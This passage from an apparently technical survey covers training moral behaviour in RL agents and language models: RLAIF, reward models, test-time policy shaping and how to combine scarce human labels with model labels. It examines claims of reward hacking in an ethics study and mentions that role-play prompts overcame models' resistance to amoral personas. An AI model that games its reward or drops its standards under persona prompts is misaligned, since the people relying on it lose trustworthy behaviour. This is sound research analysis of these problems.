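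Using a weaker model to label summaries made surprisingly little difference to the trained policy. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the smallest model's labels to the supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. This would be expected if many of the weaker model's errors were random and averaged out over many labels.

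Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, in which a language model scores every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from ordinary RLAIF with the same labeller. Direct scoring does not rely on labels for the policy's early answers, but it requires querying the language model for every new answer.

### An ethics study in which RLAIF failed

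RLAIF worked much less well in a study that dealt only with ethics. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy and reward model for each of the five categories of moral question in the ETHICS dataset.

The researchers first gave the policy, an older open model from Google called Flan-T5-XL, supervised training on 3,000 examples. Two other language models, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote justifications for verdicts on the same scenarios, and Gemini then chose the better justification in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model with 410 million parameters on these choices, with 2,000 training samples set aside per category. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write justifications that the reward model scored highly. They also tried direct RLAIF,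 with the open model GPT-OSS giving the scores.

The next table gives the share of moral verdicts that matched the human labels in ETHICS.

| Category | Base model | After supervised training | After RLAIF | After direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
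| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Supervised training raised accuracy in every category except deontology, although the researchers attribute part of the large gain in the utilitarianism category to a pattern in the order of the answers. Reinforcement learning then reversed most or all of these gains.

The reward models had looked good on the study's own measure, ranking between 64% and 94% of test pairs as expected, but the researchers had inverted two of these figures. The table below gives the accuracies before and after inversion. The last column shows how often the reward model scored the supervised policy's answer above the RLAIF policy's.

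| Category | Reported accuracy | Accuracy as labelled | Reward model favoured the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 85.7% | 85.7% | 71% |
| Virtue ethics | 71.1% | 28.9% | 51% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.1% | 64.1% | 74% |
| Deontology | 69.4% | 69.4% | 85% |
| Justice | 93.8% | 6.3% | 52% |

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues inverted the virtue and justice figures because the "rejected" justifications in those categories were more detailed than the "chosen" ones. They argue that the reward models correctly identified the more detailed answers, but they also describe the reasoning in the two sets as similar in quality. If so, these reward models had learned to recognise detail rather than good ethical reasoning.

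This is hard to rule out in the other categories because the test always counted Gemini's justification as better than Llama 2's, so a reward model could score well by recognising Gemini's style. Such an easy cue would also explain how some of the reward models became so accurate with so few labels, when those of Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 comparisons to do noticeably better than chance.

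The researchers attribute the failure to the policy being too weak to meet the standard set by Gemini's justifications, and to reward hacking, which means raising the learned reward without doing what the designer wants. Their own results make both explanations doubtful.

A policy that hacks its reward should get higher scores from the reward model. Yet in three categories, the supervised policy clearly won more of the reward model's comparisons, and in the other two the wins were almost evenly split. The researchers treat the near-tie in virtue ethics as clear evidence of hacking, because the RLAIF policy's justifications were worse. The near-tie suggests that the reward model's scores were unreliable, but it doesn't show that the policy had learned to exploit them. These are counts of wins, so a few very high scores could still have raised the RLAIF policy's average. Plotting the learned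 reward during training would settle the question, since it would rise if the policy were hacking the reward and stay flat or fall if training had failed.

The model's weakness could explain why the policy didn't improve, but not why it got worse. The same model had reached 78.6% in virtue ethics after supervised training, so it was capable of better answers than it gave after RLAIF. The policy also got worse under direct RLAIF, which used a different source of rewards. This suggests that the cause was something the two versions shared, such as the reinforcement-learning set-up, although both sources of reward may have been poor. The researchers had first tested their code on a summarisation task, but settings that work for summaries may not work for ethics.

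### Why an accurate reward can still teach poorly

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues also report that both sources of reward gave low scores, between 0 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even to well-reasoned answers. When each episode is a single answer, training usually compares its reward with the average, so the policy can learn as much from scores of 0.1 and 0.3 as from scores of 0.8 and 1.0. But it has little to learn from scores that barely differ.

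In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the policy stores a number for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities. A training step changes the number for action a, on average, in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where π(a) is the current probability of the action, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a robot is equally likely to go round a sleeping baby or wake it. If going round earns 1 and waking earns 0, this quantity is 0.25 for going round. If the rewards are 0.501 and 0.500, it is 0.00025. Both reward models rank the two moves correctly every time, but the policy learns 1,000 times more slowly from the second.

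Without rescaling, the moral reward may be too small to affect behaviour, since a difference of 0.001 can't outweigh a detour that loses two points. The designer could multiply the rewards by 1,000, and many training programs rescale rewards automatically, but this also magnifies any noise. If the scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the robot needs about 800 scores for each move before a difference of 0.001 reaches two standard errors. Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether a difference is too small to affect behaviour or too small to distinguish from noise.

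Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, reports how much such scores varied in practice. Language models played a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. They earned the game's reward plus half of a moral score based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of their reasoning from 0 to 4. The rating depended on whether the reasoning was sound and followed moral duties, whether the action matched it, and whether the player was trying to exploit the scoring.

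The standard deviation of the moral reward was 0.05 for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and 0.04 for one with 9 billion. It was only 0.01 for a model with 2 billion, a result that Singh marks as coming from earlier work. Singh argues that training on such nearly constant scores leads a model to talk ethically without changing what it does. This fits the theory, but three models are too few to separate the effect of varied scores from that of model size.

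Singh also tested a reward for moral actions instead of moral reasoning. The largest model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so this reward was positive in only 10 of 3,040 training samples. How much a reward varies therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Training has few chances to correct an agent that almost always behaves well, or one that never tries the better action.

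When prompts pressed the agents to adopt an amoral persona, the largest model resisted much better after training on either moral reward than after training on random scores. Prompts to role-play as named fictional characters still overcame this resistance. Random scores vary a great deal but are unrelated to morality, so variation alone isn't enough to produce the improvement. The improvement after the action reward is harder to explain because that reward was almost always the same. Singh suggests that rare but consistent rewards may be enough to shift behaviour, but didn't test an equally rare reward unrelated to morality.

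Both moral rewards had a drawback. The largest model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%, although the 9-billion-parameter model's did not. Nobody had checked the judge's scores against human judgments, so training may have moved the largest model towards the moral standards reflected in those scores and away from those of the people who labelled ETHICS.

### Where the moral signal enters

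Designers can also use a moral signal without adding it to the reward. They can lower the agent's value estimates for harmful actions during training, as the artificial conscience in Jiminy Cricket did, or change how a trained agent chooses between actions.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these two alternatives in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games whose choices are labelled for harms such as deception, killing and theft. They trained agents to score points in ten of the games, and gave some of the agents an artificial conscience during training.

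Their own method, test-time policy shaping, leaves the trained agent unchanged. When the agent has to act, the method mixes its probabilities with those from a moral classifier:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{moral}}(a)$$

At α = 0, the agent acts as it learned to, and at α = 1, the classifier alone determines its actions. Violations in the table are relative to those of an agent that chooses at random.

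| Agent | Share of game points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Choices based on the benchmark's labels | 13.1% | 82 |

The artificial conscience cut violations by 35% and lowered the agent's score by only two percentage points. Test-time shaping at α = 0.5 cut violations by 38% but lost almost half the points. On these totals, the artificial conscience offers the better trade-off. At α = 1, test-time shaping was little better than choosing at random.

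The formula may explain why the agent lost so many points. When four moves are equally acceptable, the classifier gives each of them 25%. At α = 0.5, an agent that would otherwise give the best move a probability of 100% takes it only 62.5% of the time, even though the choice makes no moral difference. An agent with an artificial conscience also trains with the penalty in place, so it can learn other ways to win.

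The totals put test-time shaping at a disadvantage because each shaped agent was steered away from only one kind of harm. An agent steered fully away from killing scored 50 for that violation, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience. For deception, the figures were 65 and 98. A designer who wants to prevent one harm may therefore prefer test-time shaping, which also lets them change priorities without retraining the agent.

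Test-time shaping should also be less prone to over-optimisation. The agent never trains against the classifier, so it cannot learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes over thousands of episodes. The classifier can still misjudge moves, but there are usually only a few available moves to choose from.

The main weakness of a classifier that judges only the immediate move is that it acts late. Suppose a corridor leads to a spot where every move wakes a baby. An agent with a moral penalty in its reward can learn to avoid the corridor, because the later penalty lowers the value of entering it. The classifier may let the agent enter the corridor, then reject moves only when every option is bad.

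The method can also undo moral training. Mujtaba and colleagues applied it in reverse to agents trained with an artificial conscience, and some kinds of violation, including deception and killing, became almost as common as in agents trained on points alone. Whoever sets α and the direction of the classifier can therefore make the agent's behaviour more or less ethical.

### Testing the agent against separate labels

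In the ethics RLAIF study, the reward models' accuracy did not predict that the policies would fail. The human labels in ETHICS showed how much the policies had worsened, and in three of the five categories the reward models also preferred the supervised policy. The reward-model test may also have been too easy, because the justifications used to build the preference pairs came from the ETHICS test questions. If some questions appeared in both training and testing, the reward models could have memorised them.

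Mujtaba and colleagues avoided this by training their classifiers on some games, testing the agents on others, and judging the agents' behaviour by the benchmark's own labels. If a classifier had learned features specific to its training games instead of signs of harm, its agents would have committed more violations in the new games.

Another option is to build a world that records harm separately from success. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The task reward depends on reaching a goal quickly and unharmed. A separate moral score depends on an ordered list of norms, such as minimising human deaths first and animal deaths second.

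In the standard lever problem, an agent trained on the task reward alone had a moral score of 0.04 out of 1, while random actions scored 0.30. Two other agents received the same moral cost signal during training. One subtracted the cost from its reward and scored 0.94. The other used PPO-Lagrangian, which maximises the task reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a limit, and scored 0.02. In all six problems that used this list of norms, the PPO-Lagrangian agent did no better than the agent without moral training and worse than random actions, which would not have been apparent from the task reward alone.

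In this MoralityGym test, the training cost and the final score come from the same norms, so the test can measure whether an agent has learned its moral signal but not whether the signal is right. To test a learned moral reward, a researcher could train the agent on labels from people or a language model and use MoralityGym's norms only for the final score.

Such a test still depends on which norms the designer puts first. In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. Rosen and colleagues weight the higher norm 200 times as heavily as the lower one, which gives these scores:

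| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing is the worst action under one order and the best under the other. If the labellers who trained the agent ranked these norms differently from the test's designer, the agent could fail the test even though it had learned their judgments perfectly. The researchers also note that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms matter equally.

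## How scarce human labels and plentiful model labels can be combined

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 labels on waking one baby to comfort three, and 84% of them condemn it. Fifty people also label the act, and only 40% condemn it. If the designer pools all 1,050 labels, 82% condemn the act, so the human labels have almost no effect. To give them more influence, the designer has to use them differently from the model's labels, for example to measure the model's error or to replace its least trustworthy labels.

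### Correcting an average with a human sample

One approach is to let the model label many cases, have people label a small random sample of the same kind of case, and use the sample to estimate how far off the model is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let m be a model's label and h a person's, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". With N cases that only the model labels and n cases that both label, the estimated share of "wrong" verdicts is

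$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

The first term is the average model label, and the second is the average difference between human and model labels. Suppose the model labels the robot's move as wrong in 62% of 10,000 situations. In another 200 situations, the model labels 60% of the moves as wrong and people label 48% as wrong. The model's rate is 12 points too high in this sample, so subtracting 12 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

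If the model is a poor labeller, this correction can be less accurate than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar m_N - \bar m_n)$$

Here h̄ₙ and m̄ₙ are the average human and model labels in the sample, and m̄_N is the average model label outside it. Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method chooses λ from the data, and with large enough samples it is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

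The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between human and model labels across cases. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of model labels, n human labels give as precise an estimate as n/(1−ρ²) human labels would alone. For 200 human labels, the equivalent number is 220 at a correlation of 0.3, about 390 at 0.7, and about 1,050 at 0.9. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when people label a random sample with yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method that treats the labellers as black boxes can do better. A limited supply of model labels reduces the gain. With 2,000 model labels and a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent number falls from about 1,050 to about 760.

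High agreement between the model and people doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If people condemn half of all moves and the model errs equally often in both directions, 85% agreement gives a correlation of 0.7. But suppose people condemn one move in ten, and the model condemns one in ten at random. They agree 82% of the time and the model's average is exactly right, but the correlation is zero, so the model's labels are useless for the correction. Dorner and colleagues show that the correlation can be zero at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

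Their main result is that when one model judges another, and the judge's verdicts are right less often than the tested model's behaviour is good, the correction can at most double the effective number of human labels. Suppose a trained robot acts acceptably in 95% of cases and the judge is right in 90%. Then 200 human labels with the correction are at most as informative as 400 without it. In experiments on general-knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain with yes-or-no scores stayed below twofold, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A fivefold gain from a correlation of 0.9 therefore looks optimistic, although moral labels could behave differently, especially where judging an act is much easier than choosing a good one.

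The correction also assumes that the sample represents the cases the model labels. If people judge the moves of an untrained robot, the result may not apply to a trained one, which visits different squares. People must also judge independently. If they see the model's label first and tend to accept it, the measured difference will be too small.

### Why a corrected average leaves individual labels wrong

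An earlier example had 1,000 events, 50 of them disloyal, and a model that caught 80.6% of the disloyal ones but also flagged 16.1% of the innocent ones. It flagged about 193 events. A designer who has estimated these two rates from a human sample can work back to the true share:

$$\frac{0.193 - 0.161}{0.806 - 0.161} \approx 0.05$$

This recovers the right total, 50 events in 1,000, but doesn't show which 50, so the model's flags on innocent events stay in the agent's reward. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two error rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them vary between groups of cases. This helps when a model is much worse at some kinds of cases than others, but the estimates within each group are still averages.

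If the model always gives the same label for a single case, the correction has no effect, because the two model averages are equal and cancel out, leaving only the human average.

A reward model can make better use of the correction, because its weights apply to many cases at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply their method to logistic regression, and a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features is a form of logistic regression. Instead of correcting a share, the designer corrects the loss:

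$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{human}}_n(\theta) + \lambda\left(L^{\text{model}}_N(\theta) - L^{\text{model}}_n(\theta)\right)$$

In Finding Milk, this would correct the weights for comforting and waking babies, and therefore the score of every move that affects a baby. But if the model's labels are too lenient about waking sick babies and too harsh about waking healthy ones, and the features don't include illness, the corrected weight for waking can be right on average and wrong for both groups. The guarantees also assume large samples and a fixed number of parameters, so they don't directly apply to neural networks.

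### Sending suspect labels to people

To correct individual labels, the designer has to find the ones that are probably wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers according to written criteria, and a reward model trains on those labels. They then check how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. A strongly supported label is probably typical, while one that the scores still contradict after training may be a mistake.

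The program reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people judge the next most suspect ones. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the model labels that fit well, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the training data, roughly 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. Per human label, the method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as labelling random pairs did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Relabelling 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6%, so much of the 15-point gain on HH-RLHF must have come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs and from the program's selection of labels.

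They also trained chat models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each model's answers to those the same model gave before this training.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

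These results are less impressive than they look, because the "human" labels came from existing datasets and the researchers had changed many of them. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They did this because they considered many of the original labels mistaken, and Claude did judge chat models trained on the changed labels to be better. But the changes also made the labels easier for any similar reward model to learn, so the reward model's disagreement became a better sign of a mistake than it would be with real people. They may also have removed reasonable minority views, which a moral reward might need to keep.

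The method can only find mistakes that look unusual. Qwen3-14B consistently labelled *Enchanter*'s warnings as care, so a reward model trained on those labels would have learned the same mistake, and its predictions would have matched them. The program would then have treated these labels as especially trustworthy. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the labels that fit best, amounting to fewer than one pair in a thousand. This could reveal errors that affect the whole task, but would probably miss a mistake confined to one kind of case.

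Automatic reversal is also risky for moral labels. A correct label for a rare exception, such as waking a baby because the house is on fire, contradicts the usual pattern, so the program could reverse the label before anyone looks at it.

The cases sent to people may also be the ones people find hardest. Suppose each human label on a close case is right 80% of the time, and the designer collects labels until one verdict is three labels ahead, which makes that verdict 98.5% likely to be right. This takes about five labels per case on average, so sending 6% of cases to people requires about as many human labels as labelling 30% of cases once each.

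A designer can avoid the cost of human labels by sending uncertain cases to a stronger model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model for most cases and a stronger language model, which takes more compute, for those where the reward model is uncertain. This should help when the stronger model is more accurate on those cases, but not when both models make the same mistakes.

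### Replacing model labels during training

Training can also start on model labels and switch to human labels later, as Dubey and colleagues propose for AMULED. The model's labels get the agent past its early random behaviour, so people can spend their time labelling more realistic choices. This assumes that later human labels can undo whatever the agent wrongly learned from the model.

An ablation test of RLTHF, which removed parts of the method, suggests that adding human labels is not enough. The full method repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful model labels. Five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% with these two steps, but to only 75.8% without them. This section's opening example shows why. Repeating each of the 50 human labels four times lowers the share of labels against waking the baby from 82%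 to 77%. The share reaches 40%, the human figure, only when the designer removes the model's labels on that act.

Another problem is that an agent's early training affects which actions people later see. Suppose the model wrongly labels entering any baby's square as bad, even when the baby is crying. The robot then learns to avoid all babies. If people label only what the robot does, they never see it comfort a baby, so they never label comforting as good. The designer should therefore also ask people about moves the robot could have made but didn't.

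Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used the opposite order, with people first and models later. People checked a small "gold" set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar human-labelled examples in each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair, they looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs if the reward model got it wrong, and fewer the higher the probability it gave the right answer. They looked for four at a probability of 60%, and one at 90%.

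People stopped labelling after eight rounds and about a million pairs. Language models and reward models then sorted through tens of millions more, producing a final training set of 26 million pairs. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this set averaged 75.2 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. In the researchers' ablation tests, both the human labels and the models' use of human examples contributed to the results.

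The tests cover general chatbot quality, correctness and safety, so the result may not carry over to moral dilemmas. Extending a small set of human labels this far also spreads its mistakes. If the people who checked the gold set shared a moral blind spot, the later stages would have no human labels to reveal it.

### Writing principles for a model to apply

People can also write general principles and have a model label the individual cases. They test the principles on a small sample and rewrite them if the model's labels look wrong. A principle written by one person can then guide millions of labels, which is far cheaper than labelling the cases by hand, but a badly written principle affects all of them.

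Such principles can matter a great deal. AMULED's robot woke far fewer babies when the prompt described ethical standpoints. Even with principles in the prompt, though, model labels can fall well short. RLTHF started with a prompt for HH-RLHF that defined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in a sentence each, and a reward model trained on the resulting GPT-4o labels was right on only about three quarters of new pairs.

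Principles rarely specify how much weight each consideration should get. RLTHF's prompt for summaries lists six qualities and gives more weight to those near the top, but it also states that there are no firm rules for trading them off, so the model has to decide. The model would have to do the same in Finding Milk if the principles were "comfort crying babies" and "don't wake sleeping ones", and the robot had to pass a sleeping baby to reach a crying one.

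A model specification is a document in which a developer tells a model in plain language to follow rules such as protecting people's privacy. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) similarly note in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that this approach assumes the model can reason well enough to apply a general rule to a particular case.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known method of this kind. A model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to rank pairs of answers for training. OpenTrain's article *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a second-hand account on a company blog, reports that Anthropic's 2026 constitution and its system card for Claude 4 describe a mixture of this method and human feedback. The article does not say how many human labels are still used, but it suggests that written principles reduce the need for them without removing it.

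### Writing part of the reward explicitly

A designer who can state a moral rule precisely may not need labels for it. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player one more point in that round than cooperating would, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

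The researchers wrote several rewards for this game. The utilitarian reward is the total points both players earn. The deontological reward is a penalty of ξ for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. A combined reward adds this penalty to the agent's own points. The table gives each reward when the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Own points | Utilitarian | Deontological | Combined |
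|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −ξ | 4 − ξ |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −ξ | 1 − ξ |

In any single round, the utilitarian reward favours cooperation by two points, even against an opponent who never cooperates. The combined reward favours cooperation only if ξ is greater than 1, and only after the opponent has cooperated. The two rewards therefore represent different moral views. This difference is clear from the formulas, whereas a reward model trained on thousands of labels is much harder to inspect.

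The agents learned moral strategies from these rewards, and agents that had first learned to play selfishly could change their behaviour. Some strategies also carried over to other simple games. The experiment needed no human labels, but the game already gave each player points for every outcome. The researchers acknowledge that the designer must specify the rewards for each environment. In a home, somebody would first have to decide how much a baby's distress counts, which is much of what an agent was supposed to learn from the labels.

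A designer can write a reward for the clear parts and learn the rest:

$$r_{\text{moral}} = r_{\text{written}} + r_{\text{learned}}$$

In Finding Milk, the written part could penalise every collision with a baby's cot, while labels teach the robot when comforting several babies justifies waking one. *Hybrid Approaches* argues for this kind of combination because written rules are easy to oversee but can contradict one another or miss preferences that people find hard to state. Learned values can adapt to new situations, but they need many examples and come without guarantees. These are good reasons to combine the two, but unless the designer limits the size of the learned part, it can still outweigh the written part.

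### Learning reasons from a judge's corrections

A human judge can also tell an agent why an action was wrong. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes an agent that learns reasons from such corrections. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them.

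At first, the agent may ignore a drowning person and continue with its delivery. The judge then tells it that a person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent stores this as a rule linking the fact "a person is in the water" to the duty "rescue them". In the same way, it can learn that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past them. If both duties apply but conflict, a further correction can teach the agent which has priority.

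Separate parts of the program then carry out the duties. One part can block moves that would push somebody off the bridge. Unlike a moral penalty, a block rules the move out completely. Another part can use a neural network trained to perform rescues.

In principle, three well-chosen corrections could replace labels on thousands of state-action pairs, because two rules and one priority cover every position of the agent and the people on the map. This works only if the agent can already recognise the relevant facts. Corrections can't teach it that illness matters if it has no way to detect that a person is ill.

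A fixed priority also ignores consequences and their probabilities, which Dargasz discusses as a weakness of the approach. If rescuing always comes before not pushing, the agent should push one person into danger to save another, even when the rescue is unlikely to succeed. The initial tests were promising, but the judge was a program that followed fixed rules. A real person might give inconsistent corrections or name the wrong reason, and one wrong rule would then affect every case it applied to.

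### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a human label costs 50 cents, a model label costs 0.2 cents, and a designer has $100 to estimate the share of people who would condemn a certain kind of act, averaged over many situations. The model price matches what Whittingham paid in HomeGrid, and the human price is between the prices of a quick kidney comparison and a careful transcript label.

Opinion is evenly split, so a single human label has a random error of 50 percentage points. The model has a systematic error of 10 points. If people label n situations and the model labels those and others, M in all, the best correction has a variance of

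$$0.25\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{M}\right)$$

Only human labels can reduce the first term, which is the part of human opinion that the model doesn't predict. Cheap model labels can reduce the second. With prices c_h and c_m for human and model labels, the error is smallest when

$$\frac{M}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{c_h}{c_m}}$$

The table gives the best split for three correlations, along with the results of spending everything on one kind of label.

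| How the designer spends $100 | Human labels | Model labels | Typical error, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 200 | 0 | 3.5 | 200 |
| Model only, uncorrected | 0 | 50,000 | 10.0 | 25 |
| Both, ρ = 0.3 | 196 | 975 | 3.4 | 211 |
| Both, ρ = 0.7 | 188 | 2,919 | 2.7 | 348 |
| Both, ρ = 0.8 | 184 | 3,889 | 2.3 | 473 |

At a correlation of 0.7, 94% of the money goes to human labels, even though people label only about 6% of the situations. Buying more model labels would barely help, because most of the remaining error comes from what the model can't predict. The designer doesn't know the correlation in advance, but can estimate it from a small first batch of human labels and then decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

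Paying more for a model label isn't always worthwhile. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared four language models that predicted how long students would take to respond to a question. The researchers left the most expensive model out of their final mix because it was no better than the others. The designer can also choose between kinds of human label. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats comparisons as cheaper than exact human labels and more informative than a model's predictions, and works out which cases to use them for.

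The calculation assumes that the human labelers are a representative sample of the population. If their average is off by 5 points, the typical error with human labels alone rises from 3.5 to 6.1 points. Adding model labels at a correlation of 0.7 reduces it only to 5.7, whereas recruiting a representative sample would bring it back to 3.5. Spending money on a representative sample can therefore reduce error more than spending it on any number of model labels.

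The best split also depends on how many separate estimates the $100 has to cover. Suppose a moral reward needs its own estimate for each kind of act, the correlation is 0.7, and the model is off by 10 points on each. With ten kinds, each gets $10, and the corrected estimate has a typical error of 8.5 points, still better than the model alone. At about 14 kinds, the two are equally accurate. With 100 kinds, each gets $1, which buys fewer than two human labels, and the corrected estimate has a typical error of about 27 points. The designer would then do better to use the model's uncorrected labels for most kinds of act and save the human labels for the few where a mistake would do the most harm.
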